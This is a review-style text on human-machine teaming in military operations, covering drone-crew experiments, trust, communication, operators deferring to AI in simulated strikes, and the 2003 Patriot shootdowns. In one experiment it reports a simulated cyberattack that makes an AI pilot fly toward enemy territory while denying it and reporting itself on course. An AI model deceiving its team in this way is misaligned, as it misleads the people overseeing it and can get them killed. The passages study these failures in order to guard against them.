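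Each oscillator in the Kuramoto model has only a position in its cycle, so the model can represent a late message but not a wrong or confusing one. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) address such messages in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. They draw separate OODA loops for the human and the machine, since the two may run at very different speeds, and mark every point where something passes from one loop to the other. At each point, the analyst checks a list of possible failures. The machine's output may be inaccurate or wrong in a consistent pattern. It may also differ when the same input is repeated, change sharply after a tiny change in the input, fail to show how uncertain it is, or get worse in unfamiliar conditions.

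Larwood and colleagues use the example of a fictional AI that advises an air traffic controller on where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. It was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the controller can't understand the AI's recommendation in time. One controller may then start ignoring the AI altogether, while another may follow it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues call these responses disuse and misuse. They trace the controller's difficulty back to two possible causes: data at the edge of the conditions the AI was designed for, where its performance declines, and a landing order that keeps changing in response to small changes in the input.

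The second cause has a simple remedy in some systems. Suppose a scout robot labels a shape "vehicle" whenever its confidence is above 50 percent. If confidence hovers between 49 and 51 percent, the label flickers, and the operator has to start orienting again each time. Engineers can prevent this by making the label appear at 60 percent and disappear only below 40, a technique known as hysteresis. Larwood and colleagues warn that several unstable stages in a row can make a fault grow as it passes from one stage to the next.

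The method is meant to find such faults before anyone builds the system. Larwood and colleagues illustrate it but do not test it, so it is not yet clear whether analysts who use it catch more faults than those who use established safety methods.

### Game theory and an adversary who chooses

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, treats the enemy as another decision-maker. Timothy Molloy's *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* (Australian Army Journal, 2026) argues that most AI is unsuited to military teams because its designers built it to decide alone. Such a machine treats every event it did not cause as random. Molloy calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who wrongly believed he was alone on his island.

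An invented example shows how the fallacy can lengthen trips. A supply robot can take a northern road in 10 minutes or a southern one in 14. The enemy can block one road, which adds 20 minutes for a robot that takes it. In the past, each road was blocked half the time. A planner that treats the blocks as chance calculates an average of 20 minutes by the northern road and 24 by the southern, so it always sends the robot north. Once the enemy notices, it always blocks the northern road, and every trip takes 30 minutes. A planner that accounts for the enemy's response would choose between the roads at random, with equal probability. The average trip then takes 22 minutes whichever road the enemy blocks. If the enemy blocks the northern road 60 percent of the time and the southern road the rest, neither side can do better by changing only its own plan, and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium.

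Machines can make the same mistake about their own side. Molloy's *Towards Game-Theoretic Human-Machine Teaming*, a shorter piece from the Australian Army Research Centre, describes a hypothetical foot patrol in which the soldiers suddenly stop. A robot that treats the stop as random carries on, while a better one would infer that the soldiers may have heard something its sensors can't pick up.

Teammates who can't communicate may also each make a sensible choice and get a bad result together. Molloy illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and two years each if both testify. Whatever the other does, each serves less time by testifying, so both testify. The loss from not cooperating is called the "price of anarchy." It could arise when jamming cuts off two robots from different manufacturers and each protects itself, leaving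 the squad between them without cover. Molloy advises setting teammates' goals so that this loss stays small even without a radio link.

The proposed framework follows the decision cycle. A machine observes and orients by estimating where everyone is, what they want and what they know. It then decides and acts by setting up a game from those estimates and solving it. People remain in command, although some machines could direct others under human command. The framework is conceptual, and Molloy acknowledges that the estimates will be hard to get, since autopilots have crashed aircraft after getting even basic estimates wrong, such as which way up the aircraft was.

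Estimating what a human teammate will do may be just as hard. Solutions to games usually assume that every player chooses well, but people in the Princeton experiments reliably settled on inferior options. In the foraging example, a machine that based its plan on the supervisor finding the best allocation would prepare for ten exploring robots but probably get about seven.

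## Communication between people and robots

If no soldier tells a robot why a foot patrol has stopped, the robot has to guess. A message can replace the guess with information, but it takes time to send and read, and it may arrive too late or the receiver may not understand it.

*Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019) defines team communication as the exchange of information, in words or other signals, between two or more team members, including machines. Whether a message helps depends on its content, when it arrives and whether the receiver can use it. The report "Movement, east room" may be accurate, but it is useless to a squad that has already opened the door or whose map doesn't identify the east room.

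Counting messages reveals little about whether a team is thinking together. In *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of 51 publications, Josten (2026) accepts messages as evidence of this only if their content bears on the task, another member takes it up, and it contributes to a change in the team's understanding or plans.

A robot's transparency is the extent to which it shows what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. A robot that displays all its reasoning is transparent, but it communicates nothing to an operator who is watching the street. A one-word radio warning can communicate a great deal without revealing how the robot reached its conclusion.

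### Pushing and pulling information in a drone crew

Much of the experimental evidence comes from a simulator in Arizona in which a crew of three flies a remotely piloted aircraft and photographs targets. The navigator plans the route and knows the altitude and speed limits at each target, the pilot flies the aircraft, and the photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021, *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*). Nearly all the participants were students or other local civilians, and in most of the experiments they communicated by typing.

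For each target, the navigator sends the pilot the target's name and limits. The pilot and photographer then agree on an altitude and speed that suit the camera, and the photographer tells both teammates whether the picture is good.

Team members push information when they send it before anyone asks, and pull it when they ask for it. For example, a navigator pushes information by sending the pilot flight limits without being asked. Pushing avoids the delay of asking and waiting for an answer, but the sender has to anticipate what the other person needs. Researchers divide the number of pushes by the number of pulls to get an anticipation ratio, so a crew with 30 pushes and 20 pulls has a ratio of 1.5. A higher ratio isn't always an improvement, because it also rises if people stop asking questions they should ask.

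Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, also measured the timing of the sequence:

*κ* = (*F* − *I*)/(*F* − *N*)

*I* is when the navigator sends the target information, *N* is when the pilot and photographer negotiate, and *F* is when the photographer reports a good picture. If these happen at 0, 60 and 90 seconds, *κ* is 90/30, or 3. If the negotiation starts at 20 seconds and the navigator's information arrives at 40, *κ* is 50/70, or about 0.7. A value below 1 means that the pair started negotiating before they had the navigator's information. Doubling every interval leaves *κ* unchanged, so it measures the order and relative spacing of the messages but not their speed.

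The speed of communication also matters. In the first of three experiments, Cooke and colleagues had ten teams talk over an intercom and ten type. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a typed message. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, but across all the teams, shorter delays were associated with higher scores.

### Software in the pilot's seat

In the third experiment, Cooke and colleagues gave the pilot's job to real software from the US Air Force's research laboratory. It simulated human thought processes with about 2,400 rules and had a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Thirty teams flew five missions of up to 40 minutes each. The pilot was the software in some teams, a novice participant in others, and an experimenter acting as an expert in the rest. The experimenter followed a script for sending and requesting information at the right moments.

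| Average result | Software pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1–5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Updates on one's own status | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
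| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |

Cooke and colleagues conclude that teams with the software did as well as all-human teams overall but were less efficient at each target. The difference in team scores between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.18), but with so few teams, this is weak evidence that they performed equally well. The software also stopped responding in four missions, and the researchers replaced the scores for those missions with statistical estimates.

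They also describe the teams with the software as pulling more information than they pushed. The counts don't support this, because these teams gave more status updates than they asked questions, and asked fewer questions than either of the other groups. A clearer difference is that teams with human pilots asked fewer questions as they gained experience, while teams with the software asked about as many at the end as at the start. The drop suggests that members of the teams with human pilots were learning to anticipate one another.

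The expert's teams did best on nearly every measure. This suggests that one member who shares information at the right time can improve a whole team. But the expert was human, so the result gives software designers a goal without showing that software can reach it.

### A hidden human playing the machine

In most of the later experiments, a person in another room played the part of the machine, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. It lets them give every team the same failure at the same point, which would be difficult with real software. The results show how people treat a teammate they have been told is a machine, if the participants believed it.

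People who are told that a teammate is software may not believe it. In their second experiment, Cooke and colleagues told half of 20 teams that their pilot was software, although every pilot was an ordinary participant. Afterward, 90 percent of the teammates told this said they had at some point suspected the pilot was human. The researchers point out that the question was leading, so nobody knows how many had really guessed.

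The label still had some effect. Teammates who had heard that the pilot was software were more likely to call the pilot a good team member (p = 0.003) and to want the same one again. Members of their teams also made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other teams. Cooke and colleagues take this as a sign that people want more control over a machine, but the overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

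Colebank (2008), in *Automated Intelligent Agents*, tested 36 US military officers in teams of three. Each team played a firefighting game with a fourth player, who drove the fuel truck, once with this player in the room and once with what they believed was an automated agent. The same person played both parts. Teams sent almost the same number of messages per minute with the human (2.51) as with the supposed machine (2.49). They were more likely to share information useful for making decisions when playing with the human, and more of their messages were orders when playing with the machine. They also trusted the machine less, although they performed about equally well with both.

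The officers may have been reacting to the fourth player's silence as much as to the idea of a machine. The person in that role sent a few messages when playing a human, to stay believable, but none when playing the machine, so teammates had little reason to discuss a plan with it.

In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues had a hidden experimenter pose as the drone's software pilot for 22 teams, who flew ten missions over two days. In some missions, the crew's displays lost flight data. In others, the pilot misunderstood messages or failed to anticipate what the team needed. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot head for enemy territory while denying it. Teams overcame 65 percent of the display failures and 64 percent of the pilot's errors. Only 41 percent of teams overcame the cyberattack, although the experimenters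 had pointed out the forbidden location to the navigators during training.

The score for trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale between the two days. McNeese and colleagues say in one place that 5 means strong disagreement and in another that it means strong agreement. The second version fits the other answers better. For example, participants scored 4.18 for wishing they could monitor the machine and 3.30 for wishing they could monitor their human teammate. Trust therefore probably fell, as one would expect when the machine keeps failing.

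The worst-performing teams also trusted the machine least. McNeese and colleagues suggest that low trust causes poor performance, but also acknowledge that poor performance could equally cause low trust. In what appears to be a further analysis of the same teams, Demir and colleagues found that trust in the pilot was linked to recovery from the pilot's own errors but not from display failures. The crew's pattern of communication was linked to recovery from both.

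### Training teams to share information or to expect mistakes

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested whether training could prepare crews for such failures. Thirty teams took part, ten with each of three kinds of training, and a hidden human again played the pilot.

Coordination training taught participants what information each teammate had and encouraged them to share it. In the practice mission, the pilot asked for missing information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60, in the hope that teammates would start sending it earlier. Calibration training warned participants that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. During their practice mission, the pilot responded late, and a researcher prompted participants to send the message again. The control group received only basic instruction.

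All the teams then flew five missions. The first had no failures, and each of the others had two. The table compares each kind of training with the control group.

| Measure | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming equipment failures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | Better (p = 0.024) | No clear difference |
| Efficiency at each target | Higher (p = 0.007) | No clear difference |
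| Anticipation ratio | Higher (p = 0.030) | No clear difference |
| "I trusted the pilot," after the last mission | No clear difference | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Longer trust questionnaire | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Coordination training helped with the pilot's failures but not with equipment failures, and calibration training helped with neither. The researchers had predicted that coordination training would help with equipment failures and calibration training with the pilot's failures. Coordination training may have helped because people need to keep supplying the right information when the pilot misunderstands messages, and the training had made this a habit.

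Johnson and colleagues interpret the higher trust after calibration training as better calibrated. However, the pilot had the same faults in every group, and the teams that trusted it more handled those faults no better than the control group. These teams may have forgiven the pilot's errors because they expected them. That is useful if it stops people from abandoning a good machine, but it could leave them trusting a bad one.

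Coordination training has better support. Johnson, Demir and colleagues found in *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming* that teams with this training volunteered information more often, though all three groups asked for information about equally. The advantage appeared to shrink over time, so a single practice mission may not be enough for a crew that will work together for months.

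In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues examined how the pushing of information and trust changed once failures began, in what appear to be the same thirty teams. According to the paper's abstract, both rose between humans and fell between humans and the AI. In the detailed results, however, people pushed more information to the supposed AI as well as to each other, although the increase from photographer to pilot narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The navigator pushed the most information to the pilot.

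Trust in the AI fell, but the evidence on trust between humans is contradictory. According to the discussion section, it tended to rise, but in the results the navigator's trust in the photographer was higher before the failures. The safest conclusion is that people sent more information to a machine they trusted less, which makes sense if they were correcting its mistakes. A commander therefore can't infer from heavy message traffic that a crew trusts its robot.

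The missions with failures always came last, so practice may explain some of the extra pushing of information. The experiment also could not show how people respond to a machine that anticipates their needs, because the script did not allow the pilot to push any information.

### How much a machine should explain

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory developed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model to organize what a machine tells people about itself. It borrows from a common account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is happening, understands it and predicts what comes next. A scout robot that takes a detour could report at three levels:

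| Level | What the robot shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing | "Going around the barn." |
| 2 | Why | "The track ahead is flooded." |
| 3 | What it expects, and how sure it is | "Arrival four minutes late. May lose radio contact behind the barn." |

The third level is often the most useful to a squad leader, who can use it to decide whether four minutes matter and to prepare for the robot's silence. The robot is also most likely to be wrong at this level.

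Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed several simulated uncrewed vehicles on military missions, and a software agent recommended a best and a second-best plan for each mission. The agent gave wrong advice in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as fresh intelligence. Participants made better decisions when the agent also gave its reasons and predictions, and their workload and response times did not increase.

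As the agent became more transparent, operators made better decisions and trusted it more, although it was wrong equally often at every level of transparency. The benefit was therefore the better decisions rather than the added trust. An operator who sees the reasoning behind a plan can notice that the plan does not account for a new report.

Explanations can also repair trust after a mistake. Baker and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which people who learned why an automated aid made errors trusted it more appropriately. Some who received no explanation distrusted the aid even when it was reliable.

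However, giving operators more information can make them perform worse. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes simulated convoy missions in which an operator supervised a crewed ground vehicle, an uncrewed one and a drone while watching for threats around their own vehicle. A software agent suggested route changes. Short written explanations made operators less likely to rely on the agent when they shouldn't, but unnecessary information hurt their performance.

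One drawback of detailed messages is that they take longer to read. If a supervisor receives five alerts a minute, reading them takes 15 seconds of every minute at 3 seconds each, but the whole minute at 12 seconds each. The level of detail that helps someone supervising one robot may therefore be too much for someone supervising ten.

Two-way conversation with a robot can also worsen people's performance. Lakhmani (2019), in *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, paired people with a simulated robot in a task that resembled surrounding and searching an area. Some robots only gave information, while others also asked for it. Participants found the robots that asked questions more likeable and intelligent, but missed more targets when working with them. An army that chose between the two designs based on soldiers' preferences could therefore select the one with which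 soldiers miss more targets.

In a sensible design, the robot would first report its action and any urgent prediction. It would give its reasons only when the operator asks or when it departs from the agreed plan.

### Orders from people to machines

Soldiers can abbreviate orders to one another because they share training and context, but machines have usually needed more careful wording. The Air Force's software pilot could handle some misspelled and ungrammatical messages but had trouble with the many ways people wrote, so Cooke and colleagues gave participants templates to follow. The hidden human in the thirty-team experiment imitated such limits by ignoring misspelled or unclear messages.

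Small error rates add up over a message. The software pilot correctly identified a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, 95 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get every word right in only 60 percent of ten-word messages. Some of these mistakes wouldn't change the meaning, but a person giving an order can't easily tell which ones would.

A restricted command language avoids much of this by allowing only certain words and combinations. Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet (2022) propose one called JSwarm for directing groups of robots. They modeled it on Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia that builds its verbs around three basic ones, roughly "come," "go" and "do." In their example, an artificial sheepdog steers a flock, and the same approach could steer a swarm of drones. This worked example does not show how often soldiers under stress would use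 the language correctly.

The main advantage of a command language with fixed rules is that the robot can reject an order that doesn't fit the rules instead of guessing what it means. People have to learn the language, though, and it may have no way to express an unexpected condition, such as "go around the back unless the family is still there."

A large language model can translate orders that a soldier speaks or types in everyday language into a restricted set of commands for a robot. Conventional software then checks that each command is allowed. In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit opened a contest worth up to $100 million for software that would turn plain-language orders into instructions for groups of uncrewed vehicles. The contest is evidence of demand for this technology, but it does not show how well the technology works in combat.

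The check on allowed commands catches only some errors. If a squad leader says "watch the north door" and the model produces a command to watch the south door, the command passes the check because it is allowed. An error rate for such a system should therefore count wrong actions, not wrongly transcribed words, because getting "the" wrong is harmless but getting "north" wrong may leave a door unguarded. Tests should also include engine noise, regional accents and people shouting.

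Armies already reduce misunderstandings through the readback, in which the receiver repeats an order before carrying it out. Suppose a model misinterprets 2 percent of orders and the squad leader notices nine out of ten of those mistakes in the readback. The error rate would fall to 0.2 percent, or one order in 500. If each readback takes 4 seconds, the squad leader would spend about 33 minutes listening to readbacks for those 500 orders. The readback is worth the time for an order to enter a building, but a robot ordered to stop should do so at once.

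### When the link fails

Communication with uncrewed vehicles has often failed in the war in Ukraine. Watling and Reynolds (2025), in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, estimate that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones fail to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operator's skill. Jamming is a major cause, though technical faults and bad weather also bring drones down.

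Ground robots are also harder to stay in contact with, because hills, buildings and trees block radio signals more easily near the ground. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with ground robots and drones and no infantry. People controlled the machines from a distance, so the attack still depended on communication links. Ukrainian units try to protect these links with satellite terminals, relay drones and fiber-optic cable. An enemy can't jam the cable but can cut it.

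Another solution is to make robots less dependent on the communication link. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about seven drones per hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than two with it. These are wartime estimates rather than results from a controlled trial, but they explain why armies want machines that can keep operating without the link.

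A robot that loses contact with its team can only follow earlier instructions. The team first has to agree on how long a silence counts as a lost link. Suppose a scout robot sends a signal every 5 seconds, and ordinary interference blocks one signal in ten at random. If the squad treats three missed signals in a row as a lost link, it will have a false alarm about every hour and a half. Waiting for five reduces false alarms to about one every 150 hours, but the squad takes 25 seconds to notice a real loss instead of 15. In that time, a robot moving at 2 meters a second will have gone 50 meters instead of 30.

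Without such a signal, people may not notice the loss. In Cooke and colleagues' second experiment, the researchers deliberately interrupted communication between crew members, but the crews largely failed to notice. People typing messages are used to waiting for replies, so a broken link was hard to distinguish from a busy teammate.

For the robot searching a two-story building, the squad would also need to settle several other questions before it goes in:

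- **What should it do next?** It might finish the ground floor and come out, but not start on a new area.
- **Where should it go if the way back is blocked?** The squad can name a second meeting point, so that nobody mistakes the robot for an enemy vehicle when it appears somewhere unexpected.
- **What will the people do in the meantime?** If the robot expects them to wait and they enter the building, each may endanger the other.
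- **Who else can pass on a message?** In the thirty-team experiment, one of the failures stopped the photographer from writing to the pilot, and the crew could solve it only by sending messages through the navigator.

Armed robots need a stricter rule for lost contact. Barnes and colleagues quote a 2012 US Department of Defense directive under which a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact must not select and attack targets that an authorized person had not already selected. But the situation around an approved target can change after contact is lost. A truck that an operator correctly identified as military may have civilians beside it two minutes later, so the operator also needs to set a time after which the weapon must abandon the attack.

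The squad should also decide how to check the robot when contact returns. In the simulated cyberattack on the drone crews, the link worked throughout, but the pilot used it to report that the aircraft was on course while flying it toward the enemy. After a long silence, a robot's report of its position is weak evidence. A second source, such as another drone's camera, can confirm the robot's position before anyone gives it a new order.

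## When people defer to a machine about the use of force

A second source of information helps only if people know what to do when it contradicts the first. Suppose a scout robot labels a figure in a doorway as armed, while the operator, looking at the same picture, sees a man with a broom. The operator can look again, ask someone else, overrule the robot or defer to it. Deferring means changing or giving up one's own judgment because it conflicts with the machine's output.

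Justified reliance can look the same from outside, but it rests on evidence that the machine is more likely to be right in the situation at hand. Let *p* be the operator's chance of being right and *q* the robot's. If there are two possible answers and the errors are independent, the operator's chance of being right when the two disagree is:

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

If an operator is right 72 percent of the time and a robot is right 90 percent of the time, the operator has only a 22 percent chance of being right when the two disagree, and should usually switch to the robot's answer. If the robot is guessing, the disagreement carries no information and the operator's chance of being right is still 72 percent. If shooting a resident is worse than missing a gunman, the operator needs stronger evidence to switch to firing than to switch to holding fire.

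Deference also differs from obedience. A gunner who obeys an order to hold fire may still be certain that the truck ahead is hostile, because the order governs only the gunner's actions. An adviser, human or machine, has no authority to give orders and can affect the decision only by influencing the judgment behind it.

Automation bias is a general tendency to rely on automation more than its performance warrants. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (errors of omission). The opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence for it, is called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane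 as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Two experiments on simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people defer to AI when lives appear to be at stake. Participants saw eight gray aerial photographs of buildings, each for 0.65 seconds. Four had a checkmark, meaning enemies, and four had a tilde, meaning civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

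A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant. It did not analyze the pictures, and it disagreed in half of the 12 trials regardless of whether the participant was right. The participant identified the target again, gave a new confidence rating and chose whether to fire a missile. Participants did not learn during the task whether they had been right. To make them take the choice seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers had also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so a participant could not protect civilians by never firing.

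| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults online |
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Reversed decision to kill or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
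| Change in confidence: kept answer, robot agreed | +16.0 | +16.1 |
| Change in confidence: kept answer, robot disagreed | −9.5 | −8.4 |
| Change in confidence: reversed answer after disagreement | −0.5 | +4.0 |

The sixth row compares each participant's final choice about the missile with their first identification. Participants count as having reversed if they first identified enemies and then withdrew, or first identified allies and then fired.

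The robot's disagreement did not depend on the correct answer, so it was right only when the participant had been wrong, which was about 28 percent of the time in the first experiment. Participants had some sense of when to resist. If their first answers were as accurate on these trials as on the others, they gave up about 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 70 percent of correct answers and 62 percent of wrong ones. That conflicts with Holbrook and colleagues' finding that correct answers were again less likely to change, so the published figures for that experiment are not quite consistent.

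People who switched to the robot's answer had initially been less confident than those who kept their own, at about 49 out of 100 in the first experiment compared with 66. They were no more confident after switching, so they had deferred without being convinced that the robot was right.

Participants were more willing to change their minds about a target they had identified as an enemy than one they had identified as a civilian. The robot's disagreement was therefore more likely to stop a strike than to start one. This is somewhat reassuring, but in both experiments some people fired on targets they had first identified as civilians.

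A humanlike appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-size humanoid robot in the room had no more influence than its projected image. The second compared three robots on a screen. When a robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identifications 67.9 percent of the time with a humanoid that spoke and gestured, 68.9 percent with a box of cameras that spoke the same lines, and 65.1 percent with the same box when it gave its verdicts as text. Conversation raised the reversal rate by about three percentage points, and adding a face and body did not raise it further.

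Neither experiment included a human adviser, so the results do not show that people defer to a robot more than they would to a stranger. Being asked twice does not explain the reversals, because almost nobody changed their answer when the robot agreed.

### Expert standing without authority

The robot had no authority over participants and told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Yet in the second experiment they rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Those who thought the robot more intelligent also reversed their answers more often, which Holbrook and colleagues take as evidence that people were responding to its apparent competence and not just conforming. Participants gave the ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly to make sense of having followed it.

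People can come to treat a machine as an expert without anyone appointing it as one. In these experiments, the robot said it was programmed to process this kind of image, and it always gave an answer, while the participants were unsure of theirs. Their confidence rose by 16 points when the robot agreed, so they could take its guesses as confirmation. They never received results that would have shown the robot was guessing. An operator who identifies vehicles for a distant strike may work under similar conditions, since they may learn the outcome weeks later or not at all.

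In one small experiment, higher formal rank weakened a machine's influence, contrary to what might be expected in a military team. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, had 31 civilians in Australia guide simulated aircraft past a danger zone with advice from software agents. Each agent had a human or mechanical face and wore one, two or three stars. The participants held two-star rank, so the agents were their subordinates, peers or superiors. All the agents had the same error rates.

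Participants accepted only about 21 percent of the recommendations. Their odds of accepting one from a humanlike agent were 1.53 times as high if the agent had one star instead of three. For example, if they accepted 20 percent of the three-star agent's recommendations, they would have accepted about 28 percent of the one-star agent's. When things went wrong, they also blamed the one-star humanlike agent less than the three-star one, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.92 points on hard missions. Gall and Stanton suggest that their participants, who scored low on deference to hierarchy, disliked taking direction from superiors.

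Participants may not have read the stars as rank at all. When they rated each agent as a leader or a follower, they gave all six nearly the same score (p = 0.92), and Gall and Stanton urge caution about every finding on rank. The humanlike faces also differed in hair and eye color. The analysis appears to treat about 8,200 responses from 31 people as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The study uses "trust" to mean accepting advice, which is reliance. Gall and Stanton also conclude that people took more of the blame themselves when working with low-rank agents, but participants were asked only about blaming the partner.

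### From civilians to officer cadets

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task did not resemble real military targeting. Participants had to remember a symbol that had vanished, so they had nothing to check when the robot disagreed. A trained analyst can enlarge an image, compare it with yesterday's or call a colleague. The results are therefore most relevant to soldiers who cannot do these things, perhaps because the picture has gone or there is no time to look again. Training and experience could reduce deference, while fear and fatigue could increase it.

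In a larger experiment, people could check advice against what they saw themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and time was limited to 7 or 10 seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI, described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

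People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 percent for those with the least, peaked at 25 percent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Skill at the task also made people less likely to switch. Those who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Switching was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct.

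Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for practice scores, attitudes to AI, background in AI, age and sex.

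This is the best evidence here that people in military training defer less, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training is the reason. West Point selects its students, the cadets were all at one American academy while the public came from nine countries, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Cadets are also not yet officers, and they were in no danger when they took the survey for a little course credit.

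The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and interprets this as widespread algorithm aversion. The number of rounds analysed makes that interpretation doubtful. The 702 members of the public each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, so they should have received advice in about 1,560 easy rounds. The advice should have contradicted their first answer in only about half of those, yet the analysis covers 1,592. It seems to include people whose first answer was already right, and to count them as rejecting the advice when they kept that answer.

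Cadets responded to the description of the adviser. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when it was described as "extensively tested" and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the public's rate barely changed. Kahn and colleagues treat this as good calibration, and test results are a sensible guide outside the laboratory. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. An organization that overstates how well it has tested a system could therefore lead its most attentive officers to rely on the system too much.

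### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defense batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software classifies what its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

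Their main check was an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer. Its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so its crew had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without a working one. The Patriot could also have used a second, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded it.

The check was weaker than it looked, because the software already counted a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. A single broken transponder therefore helped to produce the alarm and then appeared to confirm it. The other sign was the flight path of the aircraft, a Tornado descending to land, which fit the software's criteria because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was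 known to have.

The crew might have caught the mistake with an independent view of the airspace, but their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But if the alarm had been real, they could have been killed while they waited.

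The Ministry of Defence found that the crew had complied with the rules for self-defense. US Central Command reached the same conclusion and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Less is public about the second shootdown, on April 2, which killed Lt. Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The fullest account is *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s and led the Army's later study of the human causes. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to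 prepare them. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

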